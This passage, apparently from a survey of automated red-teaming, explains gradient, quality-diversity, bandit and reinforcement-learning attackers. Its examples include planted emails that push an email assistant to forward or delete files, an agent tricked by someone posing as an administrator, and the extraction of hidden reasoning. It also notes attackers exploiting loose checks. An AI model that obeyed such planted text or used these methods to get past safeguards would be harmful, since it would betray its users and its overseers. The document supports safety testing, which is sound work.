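If testers have the target's weights, they can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the request and tries to make the target begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. *Claudini* (2026) writes the quantity to reduce as L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | context, t₁…tᵢ₋₁), where x is the added string, the context is the full input including x, and the tᵢ are the tokens of the chosen phrase. The gradient of L indicates which token replacements are likely to help. The program tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that GCG originally succeeded on 100% of harmful behaviours with Vicuna-7B and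 88% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but needed a great deal of computation. Because GCG always follows the locally best change, it can also settle on a poor string or give unstable results from one prompt to the next, according to *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). Against a closed model, testers can only reuse strings they found on an open one. In Luo and Han's tests, such strings succeeded on 15% of goals against GPT-4o, where plain requests succeeded on 7%, and on 2% against Claude Sonnet 4, where plain requests succeeded on 5%. Gradient search therefore suits open-weight models and developers who test their own models.

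### Quality-diversity search

A search that maximises a single score can keep selecting the same effective attack family, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This is acceptable when testers care about one goal, but in a survey of a model's weaknesses, repeated versions of the same attack add very little. Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, looks for the best attack of each kind instead.

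Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to apply it to attacks on language models. Their program stores attacks in an *archive*, a grid with one cell for each combination of features. In the main experiments the features were ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play, which gives 100 cells. After filling the archive with some initial prompts, the program repeats these steps:

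1. It selects a stored attack at random as the parent and a different cell as the destination. Cells with weak attacks are more likely to be chosen as destinations.
2. A language model, the "mutator", rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk and then its style. If the result is too similar to the parent, the program discards it.
3. The target responds to the new attack.
4. A judge compares this response with the one that the destination's current occupant produced. If the new response is more unsafe, the new attack takes over the cell. An empty cell accepts the new attack without a contest.

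A small archive for the email assistant could have three unsafe actions as rows and three styles of planted email as columns. In the invented example below, each number is how many times an attack succeeded in ten tries. The arrow marks the only cell that changes over two rounds.

| Unsafe action | Claimed authority | Urgency | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the test file | 6 | 2 | empty |
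| Deletes a message | 1 | empty | 0 → 4 |
| Moves a calendar entry | empty | 3 | 1 |

In round one, the program selects the email that claims authority and asks for the file (6) as the parent. The destination is the cell for emails in another language that ask the reader to delete a message, whose occupant has never succeeded (0). The mutator changes the requested action from forwarding to deleting, then rewrites the email in another language. The new email succeeds four times out of ten, so it replaces the old occupant, while the parent stays in its own cell.

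In round two, the program happens to pick this new email (4) as the parent. The destination is the cell for moving a calendar entry with an urgent message (3). The mutator's new version succeeds only twice, so the program discards it. A score of 2 would have beaten the occupants of two other cells, but a new attack is compared only with the occupant of its destination cell.

A search that kept only the best attack would have discarded the email that scored 4, because the original email scored 6. The archive kept it, so the search could build on it in the next round. Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether this matters by running one version that ignored the stored attacks and another that only rewrote attacks within their own cell. Both did worse than the full method.

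With only ten submissions per attack, chance decides many close comparisons between attacks, and the stored scores of the winning attacks tend to be too high. Testers who want to report a success rate should rerun the attacks in the final archive and use the new results.

#### What a full archive shows

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B drew an unsafe response. Because an archive contains only the winning attacks, this figure is closer to the share of cells in which the search found a working attack than to the success rate across all the attacks tried.

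Samvelyan and colleagues' method succeeded much less often when they set it 100 specific goals. With 1,000 prompts, it achieved seven goals according to a strict judge and 41 according to a more lenient one. PAIR, using the same mutator model and 2,000 prompts, achieved one and 11 respectively. The researchers note that an open-ended search is less likely to find a prompt for one particular behaviour, so it suits surveys better than single goals.

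The similarity check in step 2 shows how misleading the success rate can be on its own. The check removed about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search copied effective prompts into many cells, which raised a measure of prompt overlap from 0.42 to 0.79 (1 would mean complete overlap).

Samvelyan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the attacks. The success rate of 300 other attacks, taken from separate archives, fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. Replaying only stored attacks would have made the problem look almost solved.

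#### Costs, failures and later versions

Quality-diversity search requires only text access, but it needs many calls because every round uses the mutator, the target and the judge. It also needs scores that distinguish better attacks from worse ones. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used an archive of 216 cells for combinations of strategy, encoding and prompt length. The search filled 36 cells and stopped finding new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even the best attacks all received the same middling score of 0.4, so the search had no higher-scoring attacks to build on. The judge may be partly responsible, since it only looked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of the 50 replies Mitra checked by hand. All the attacks also used the same vague placeholder request, so the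 results provide little evidence about specific harms.

The grid also limits the results to kinds of attack that have a cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* replaces the grid with "species", which are groups of prompts with similar text. Dang and colleagues keep the grid but store every attack that scores above a threshold. Their program, RainbowPlus, collected an average of 10,418 prompts against the small model Ministral-8B, compared with 100 for the original method.

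Dang and colleagues also report that RainbowPlus had much higher success rates than Rainbow Teaming, but their version of Rainbow Teaming was weak. It succeeded with 36% to 47% of its prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues had reported about 92% against Llama 3 8B. Dang and colleagues used half as many rounds and a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, which may explain much of the difference. RainbowPlus was far less effective against proprietary models. It succeeded on 29% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o Mini and 6% against GPT-4.1 Nano, roughly twice the rates for unaltered requests.

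### Adaptive Instruction Composition

A more recent approach also aims for variety but uses a large stock of existing material instead of a grid. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on WildTeaming, which draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics from the internet. WildTeaming picks a request and some tactics at random and instructs an attacking model to combine them. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than 8 trillion ways, so most of the combinations tried at random fail.

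Adaptive Instruction Composition chooses the combinations with a small neural network, while the attacking model itself stays unchanged. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations and converts the texts into numbers that reflect their meaning. For each combination *k*, the network supplies an expected score *μₖ* and an uncertainty *σₖ*, which is larger for combinations unlike those it has already tried. The program then draws a random value for each combination and picks the highest:

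*rₖ* ~ Normal(*μₖ*, *σₖ*²), chosen combination = the *k* with the largest *rₖ*

This rule, called Thompson sampling, balances repeating what works against trying something new. Suppose one combination has an expected score of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has an expected score of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Given only these two, the rule would choose the second about a quarter of the time. The attacker writes an attack from the chosen combination, the target replies, and the judge's verdict updates the network. If the attack succeeds, the program blocks that exact combination from future use, so that repeating it can't raise the success rate.

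Zymet and colleagues compared this rule with random choice over 10,000 trials per target. They used a cautious setting that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. The table gives success rates per attempt.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
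| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The aggressive setting found the most successful attacks but not the widest range. Against Llama 3 70B, it had 4,500 successes covering 1,052 distinct harmful requests, while the cautious setting had 1,552 successes covering 1,321. Random choice had about 3,600 fewer successes than the aggressive setting but covered only 188 fewer requests (864). The cautious setting is therefore better for a survey, even though its success rate is only about a third of the aggressive setting's.

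The network's training partly transferred to another model. Trained only against Mistral-7B, the network reached 18.4% on Llama 3 70B in the cautious setting and 25.4% in the aggressive one, still well above random choice. Testers could therefore train the network on a cheap model before using it on an expensive one.

Zymet and colleagues also tested the method on 400 HarmBench requests, with up to 150 attempts at each. It succeeded on 100% of the requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best earlier method they listed, had reached 97.6% and 67.2% against the same models, and TAP had reached 62.5% and 24.4%. These figures are weaker evidence for the selection rule than the 10,000-trial comparison. The researchers took the other methods' results from an earlier paper, and the comparison leaves out random choice, which might also have done well with 150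 attempts per request.

The gain over random choice took little extra time. A run lasted 10 to 12 hours with either method, or 100 to 120 hours of GPU time for a Llama 3 70B target. However, all three targets were open models that are now well behind the leading ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The method can also only vary its stock of requests and tactics, whereas an attacker like PAIR can in principle produce a tactic that nobody has recorded.

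### Matching the method to the use

A team that tests every new version of a product needs a fast, repeatable check. Before a release, it may want a broad survey. It may also want to spend its whole budget on a single goal that is especially dangerous.

| Use | Suitable methods | Access and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick regression check, to see whether a change has reopened a known weakness | Templates and transformations, run with a scanner such as garak | Text access; one target call per prompt | The target may resist familiar prompts and still fail on new ones |
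| Broad survey of many risks and styles | Model-written test cases as a first pass, then quality-diversity search or Adaptive Instruction Composition | Text access; often thousands of target calls | The search misses attacks outside its grid or stock of material |
| Deep search on one goal | PAIR or TAP, with plain repetition as a comparison; gradient search if the weights are available | Text access and tens to hundreds of target calls; gradient search needs the weights and much more computing | Uninformative replies can stall the search, and the result covers only one goal |

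## Trained attackers and autonomous red-teaming agents

An attacker that runs on fixed instructions, as in PAIR or TAP, starts each new goal with the same skill, however many attacks it has already written. Testers can train the attacker to improve with practice, or they can give a strong general-purpose model better tools and let it work alone for hours. OpenAI took the first approach with GPT-Red in July 2026, and Anthropic took the second with Anvil, which it announced in November.

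### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on scores for its own attacks, so nobody has to supply examples of good ones. The training program converts the judge's verdict on each attack into a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the attacker's weights to make attacks like the successful ones more likely.

One widely used version, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attacks on the same goal with one another. The attacker writes a group of attacks, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then calculates an "advantage" for each attack:

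*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r* + *η*)

where *η* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. If 4 attacks in a group of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is almost 4, so a rare success changes the attacker more than a common one. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. This makes it hard to train a weak attacker against a strong target.

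The program also needs *validity checks*, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including cheating. In GPT-Red's training, an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. Wallace and colleagues use ordinary code and language models to check, for example, that a planted tool response has the expected format and is not too long. For jailbreaks, they also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

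Some loopholes remain in the automatic checks. In one exercise, the target's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the attack counted as a success because the Chinese characters set off the check. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacking models often exploit ambiguous cases like this. A high success rate in training may therefore include some successes that no developer would worry about, so testers need to read a sample of the successful attacks.

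### Why training narrows the range of attacks

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage varied attacks. Once one kind of attack works, training makes the attacker produce it more often, so it makes up more of the next batch and more of that batch's successes.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an attacker writes half its attacks in style A, which succeeds 40% of the time, and half in style B, which succeeds 30% of the time. After each round, it adjusts its mix of styles to match the mix among its successes. After ten rounds, about 95% of its attacks will be in style A. The overall success rate will have risen only from 35% to 39%, and the attacker will have almost stopped testing a weakness it could exploit nearly as often.

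*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that attackers can narrow their range of attacks even when the target is trained at the same time. Training the target should counteract this, because a target that learns to refuse one style of attack makes another more rewarding. The study, published in November, aimed to reproduce an earlier report of the same narrowing, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the target.

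In each round, the attacker trained twice and the target once. Before each of its training sessions, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, and a judge model scored the target's replies. The target then trained on the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. It also trained on harmless requests so that it would not refuse everything. Three separate runs of 12 rounds each produced 110,592 attacks in total.

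After every training session, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Tava converted each attack into numbers that reflect its meaning and measured the average distance *d* between attacks on the same request. The study's main measure compares this spread with that of the untrained attacker:

Attack Diversity Retention = sum of *d* over all requests, trained attacker / sum of *d* over the same requests, untrained attacker

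A value of 1 means the attacker is as varied as before, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of its spread. Before training began, Tava decided to count a run as having lost diversity only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker still worked. The table lists the results for runs 1, 2 and 3 in order. The success rate is the share of the 26 requests on which the first attack broke the original, unretrained target.

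| Stage | Diversity retained | Success at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 / 1 / 1 | 4% / 0% / 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08 / 0.84 / 0.79 | 42% / 4% / 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 92% / 38% / 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.63 | 85% / 58% / 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In two of them, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within the first two training sessions. The narrowing could not be seen in the success rates. By the end, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on every request in all three runs, compared with 15% to 23% of requests before training.

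The mix of successful attacks also changed. Pooled across the runs, requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical question grew from 14% of successes in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another form, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. In the first run, one attack family made up 79% of the final batch's successes. In the third run, the largest family made up only 32%, although the overall spread of attacks had fallen as far as in the first. A tester who only counted attack families would have missed most of the narrowing in the third run.

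Part of the measured loss arose because the attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention at round 12 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and the intervals extended above 0.75. Tava also decided to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the published intervals somewhat optimistic. The attackers probably did narrow, by roughly 30% to 40%, but without a comparison run using a fixed target, the study can't show whether training the two models together increased or reduced the loss.

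Testers who train their own attacker can save copies from several stages of training and use them together. In the first run, the round-4 attacker's attacks were still as varied as the untrained model's, and it already succeeded on its first attempt for 42% of the requests.

### Rewarding novelty

An older remedy is to pay the attacker for variety. In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. In its simplest form, the idea is

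total reward = success + *λ* × novelty

where novelty is a measure of how much an attack differs from earlier ones, and *λ* sets how much that difference is worth. Later that year, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI also rewarded attacks that differed from the attacker's past attempts.

*λ* and the measure of novelty are hard to choose. If *λ* is too low, the attacker still settles on one technique, and if it is too high, the attacker can earn rewards with unusual text that never works. A measure that compares wording can also reward the same trick in new words. Tava notes a similar problem in measuring diversity, where paraphrases of one template can pass a check for near-duplicates.

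### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it with roughly as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model, which Wallace and colleagues call the largest safety training run ever documented. They used *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets train against each other. The training program repeats seven steps:

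1. It picks a situation, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one target model.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the response from one of the target's tools, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also receives some background, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker writes drafts, tries them on the target and submits a final version. The program discards the target's responses to the drafts.
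4. The program checks that the attack and the situation are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero.
5. The program inserts the final attack at the chosen place, and the target continues its work from there.
6. The program calculates the rewards. The attacker earns its reward by achieving the goal, and the target earns its own by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

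The target also has to finish the task in step 6, so it can't earn a full reward by ignoring every email and web page. The email assistant, for example, would be safe but useless if it never opened a message.

OpenAI built the situations in step 1 from tasks that it already used to train its models in browsing, handling email and calendars, calling software functions and writing code. It added a place where the attacker could insert text. In some tasks the attacker submits an image instead, such as an advertisement on a web page. Each new kind of training task for OpenAI's products can therefore become a new setting for attacks.

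Success rates rose and fell during training as the attacker repeatedly found an approach that worked, the target learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old skills as it learned new ones. Targets trained against this attacker also became more robust than targets trained against a model with fixed instructions, even one that could test its drafts.

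### Testing drafts on the target

To use the tool in step 3, GPT-Red saves a draft attack in a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the draft into the target's work, runs the target, and returns what the target did, along with feedback from judge models. The attacker can then edit the file and try again. It can also write code that produces many variations of an attack. In one exercise, the target was guarding a secret PIN, and the attacker used repeated queries to divide the remaining possibilities until it found the number.

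Wallace and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps. They gave an attacking model with fixed instructions the same number of queries to the target, either as separate attempts or as one sequence in which it saw each result before writing the next draft. The model achieved more goals with the sequence, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The attacking model was a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals and isn't available outside OpenAI.

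The tool gives GPT-Red more information than an outsider would have. GPT-Red can often see everything the target did after reading the draft, as well as the probabilities the target assigned to its words. This helps find weaknesses before a release, but GPT-Red's success rate therefore doesn't directly estimate what an outsider would achieve.

### Training against many targets

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training the attacker but not the target made this more likely. It also produced attackers that did well against the target they had trained on and worse against others.

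OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker against many models at once, including models that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. No single technique works on all of them, so the attacker gets more reward by testing each target for its particular weaknesses. To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work there, which suggests that the attacker had adapted them to the target.

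Unlike a novelty reward, this method doesn't need a measure of how different two attacks are, because it judges new ideas by their effect on the targets. However, attacks specific to each target could still resemble one another, so the replay test is less direct evidence of variety than a measure like Tava's. Wallace and colleagues also report wide variety among GPT-Red's attacks within the same situation, but they base this on reading examples.

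The method also requires a range of target models. OpenAI had its own earlier models, including versions that had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A small company would have to assemble a similar range from open models.

### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

To compare AI attackers with people, Wallace and colleagues used the scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition. They replaced the human competitor's attack in each scenario with one written by an AI attacker, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors, and it did clearly better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did best and was well ahead of the humans. It tended to call the target more often than GPT-5.5, but it also won when both made the same number of calls, so its lead did not come only from trying more often.

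A second test used ten tasks in which the attacker had to extract data from a coding agent. The attacker could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones. Testers who only need to find easy weaknesses may therefore get much of the benefit of a trained attacker from a model that hasn't been trained to attack, if it has a good tool for querying the target.

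Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. The competition test could not have shown this advantage, because the scenarios were fixed before GPT-Red began. It measured how well each attacker could exploit the scenarios it was given, while a human red team may also notice a way to attack that the developers had not thought of.

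### GPT-Red as a general-purpose attacker

GPT-Red is the clearest example so far of a general-purpose trained attacker. OpenAI wanted testers to be able to use it on a new product without retraining it. GPT-Red was not trained on the competition's scenarios or the coding agent.

The most realistic test involved a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. An AI agent from Andon Labs ran it, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation in which to practise. They asked it to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real system by posing as a trusted administrator.

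This result covers one product, and the attacker had a simulation of it to practise on. It is good evidence that skills from training can carry over to an unfamiliar system, but it doesn't measure the success rate across products. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection, so the prompt injection results may not apply to testing a chatbot for harmful advice.

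### Anvil's parallel sessions

Anthropic built an automated attacker because, as its safeguards improved, people found fewer serious weaknesses in the time available. It had relied mainly on outside contractors and on a bug bounty, which pays people who report successful jailbreaks. In one bounty on biological weapons, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others.

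In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of matching or beating the combined efforts of all its bounty participants by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's confidence at the time as moderate and lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

The resulting system, Anvil, runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel. Each session attacks the target model together with its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and replies for harmful content. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, and each session then revises its requests based on how the target responds. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news account of the announcement, explains that Anvil depends mainly on Claude's general reasoning and agentic abilities. By contrast, much of GPT-Red's skill comes from its training as an attacker.

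Running many sessions separately also gives some protection against a narrow search, because if one session gets stuck on an approach that doesn't work, the others can still try something else. But they all use versions of the same model, so they may miss the same attacks.

### Anvil against people

Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas.

| Area | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: 8 questions, each with 3 generations of classifier | Bounties lasting weeks to months | More severe result on 23 of the 24 pairs and an equal result on the other, in 24 to 48 hours |
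| Cyberattacks: 6 tasks, each on 4 versions of the target | Tried 22 of the 24 pairs and reported success on 11 | Succeeded on all 24, with the first success after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

The biological result compares the best human submission for each pair with Anvil's best. Anthropic gives the same figures in its safety roadmap and judges the automated findings more substantial overall. According to 智东西, Anvil's results were more severe on average for the same number of requests. Anvil also found better "universal" jailbreaks, which are templates that work on several questions with small changes. However, people found some kinds of attack that Anvil did not.

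In the cyberattack comparison, the number of successes depended heavily on how success was defined. Anthropic counted an attack only if the protected target carried out every step. The human experts reported 11 successes, but Anthropic's researchers found that in nine of them the experts had used a second model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the code, so only two counted. The rule makes sense for measuring how well the target's safeguards work, but a real criminal could also use a second model, so the other nine results are still some evidence about the risk.

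In the test on hidden reasoning, the figure of 435 requests rests on a single event, the first success, which chance affects more than an average over many successes. The wider results still favour Anvil, which had broken at least 38 of the 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first success. Its worst leaks were about as severe as the experts', so its advantage here was efficiency and breadth.

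Better information may partly explain Anvil's lead. Its tools let it probe the scores that the classifiers assign to a request, which members of the public probably can't see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that direct access to such scores helped government testers from the United States and Britain refine their strategies and find vulnerabilities faster. A fairer test of skill would give Anvil and the public the same information.

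### The effect of tools and the underlying model

Anthropic also compared Anvil with its best previous system. With a similar budget, Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks (95%), and the older system succeeded on 75 (60%). The older system could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different continuation, but it had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. This suggests that better tools can uncover many weaknesses that an earlier automated campaign missed.

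Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) automate the design of the attacking system itself. They argue that workflows designed by people reflect their designers' biases, and that exploring alternatives by hand takes a lot of resources. In their program, AgenticRed, language models propose complete red-teaming systems, and an evolutionary process selects among them and carries knowledge from each generation to the next. Like the quality-diversity searches, AgenticRed improves candidates over generations, but each candidate is a whole method of attack instead of a single prompt.

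智东西 reports that Anvil usually broke through the target's safeguards more often when it ran on a stronger version of Claude. A published success rate should therefore come with the name and version of the attacking model. If a developer repeats last year's campaign with the same attacking model and gets the same low score, people using a newer model may still find the target easier to break than it was last year.

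When an attacker succeeds on nearly every task, the number of messages it needs is more useful than its success rate for comparing safeguards. Most of the cyberattack tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages when the target had no safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 when it did. The largest increase was 28-fold. The attacker still succeeded, but the safeguards made its work slower and more expensive and gave the developer more messages in which to notice it.

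### Blocked attackers and outside testers

Anvil's results depend on running the attacking model without its own safeguards. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of those at the first request, according to 智东西. Such safeguards would make it hard for a criminal with an ordinary account to run a copy of Anvil on a protected Claude model, but they would also stop an independent tester who has only ordinary access.

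Only about three of 100 sessions would run to the end, and a program that counted the other 97 as failed attacks would report a very low success rate even for a weak target. Testers should therefore record sessions in which the attacker was blocked or refused separately from those in which the target resisted.

An outside tester can use an open model as the attacker, or another company's model if its terms and safeguards allow it. Stronger attacking models succeed more often, so a weaker substitute will tend to make the target look safer than it is. The developer's own test may therefore be the most thorough available, and outsiders who can't use the same attacker will find it hard to check.

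Developers can reduce this problem by giving approved testers an exemption. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. For cybersecurity work on Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic said it expected to block red teaming and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". It acknowledges that professionals do this work legitimately, and that it differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission.

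A tester who relies on an exemption depends on the company under test, which can withdraw the exemption. In October 2026 Anthropic promised to publish, by 15 December, a policy proposal on "embedded" outside evaluators, who would get deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually have. It said the proposal would cover how evaluators are paid, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Until such arrangements exist, readers of an outside test should check which attacking model it used and whether that model refused part of the work.

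### Agents that build scenarios to test behaviour

GPT-Red and Anvil look for a definite forbidden result, such as a leaked file or a working cyberattack. Other failures involve no forbidden request. A model may flatter a user who is wrong, or hide a mistake in its own work, during an otherwise ordinary conversation. A test for such behaviour has to create a situation in which it could occur.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, tests a target model in a situation that the tester describes in a few sentences. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the responses of any tools that the target tries to use, often over many turns. A judge model then reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception. With Bloom, which Anthropic released later the same year, the tester instead describes a behaviour, such as excessive flattery. The software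 writes many scenarios that might bring out that behaviour, runs them and measures how often it appears. Petri is therefore better suited to exploring what a model might do, and Bloom to measuring one known problem.

Neither tool needs an outside attacker in its threat model, although a tester can include one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists jailbreaks, deception and flattery among the failures that tools such as Petri can quantify.

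The tools are also useful for checking whether an improvement on a benchmark is real. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain a model to do better on public tests of ten problems, including deception. A model can improve on such tests by learning their format, so the researchers also tested the retrained model with Petri, which uses long conversations rather than a list of questions. The best retraining method against deception also made the model safer in these conversations, which is stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than the benchmark score alone.

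An invented scenario may still be unlike anything real users do. Rahn and colleagues therefore search for categories of user request, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to violate its character specification, a written account of how it should behave. The categories should be broad enough to turn up in real use but specific enough to cause violations reliably. A developer can then look for similar requests in real conversations and estimate how many users the problem affects, which is much harder with a single elaborate scenario.

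## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A campaign can produce thousands of replies, and the judge has to separate successes from failures. Small error rates matter most when successes are rare. If 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the others as successes, about half of the reported successes will be false.

### Four kinds of judge

| Kind of judge | Good fit | Main weakness |
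|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | Goals with a visible effect, such as a sent file | Misses successes that the rule does not describe |
| Classifier | Screening many replies for familiar kinds of harm | Its categories may not match the goal |
| Language model with a rubric | Open-ended replies whose content matters | Results depend on the rubric and the model |
| Expert | Technical content, and checking the other judges | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

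A programmatic check is code that looks for one definite effect. It should be the first choice when the attack's goal has such an effect, because other judges can mistake an attempted action for a completed one. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, compared the verdicts of two automated judges with records of what the agents had done. The judges were right in 94% and 98% of the sampled cases, and every error was a report that an attack had worked when the required effect never occurred. A programmatic check can still be too narrow. For example, a check that looks only for attachments will miss a file whose contents the email assistant pastes into a message.

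Judging some technical outputs requires specialist software, because their text reveals little about the risk. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, studied biological outputs from 32 models and found that the best language-model judge caught only 17.5% of the outputs that specialist tools flagged. The tools only make predictions, so their flags do not prove harm.

A classifier is fast and cheap to run, but it can only apply the categories it learned in training. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used safety classifier, detected only 30% of the instructions planted in tool outputs. Its categories describe harmful content, and a planted instruction to forward a file contains none. Classifiers can also be too strict. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message jailbreaks, Llama Guard marked many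 harmless answers as unsafe. A judge based on a GPT model raised far fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often overall.

A language model can judge whether an attack succeeded by following a rubric, a written set of criteria for success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on the same human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The two best judges divide the decision into smaller steps, and judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. StrongReject first checks whether the target refused, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. On 400 replies that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and StrongReject 89.5%.

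Requiring evidence also helps make a language model's verdicts checkable. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a model as a judge to find security flaws in computer code. The model had to choose from a fixed list of flaws and quote the lines that contained each one, and the researchers took a majority vote over several passes. As a basic test of the judge, they also built pairs of programs, one secure and one with a known flaw. Experts audited 210 of the judge's verdicts and found about 86% correct.

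Using a small model as the judge saves money but risks missing successful attacks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters all undercounted successful jailbreaks, in the worst cases by more than a factor of twenty. On one collection of replies, they found no successes, although larger judges and people found many. The small judges tended to label help as evasion when it was presented as fiction or in the past tense. Testers can catch the extreme cases at no cost by counting how often the judge uses each label.

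Experts are the best judges of whether a reply would really help someone cause harm. They are too slow to read every attempt, so testers mainly use them to confirm reported successes and to check automated judges. Their labels are not perfect. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that trained people also find replies produced under attack harder to assess than ordinary ones, particularly when the text is encoded or written as a story. Disagreements between human judges limit how accurate any automated judge can appear when it is scored against their labels.

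### Yes-or-no verdicts and severity

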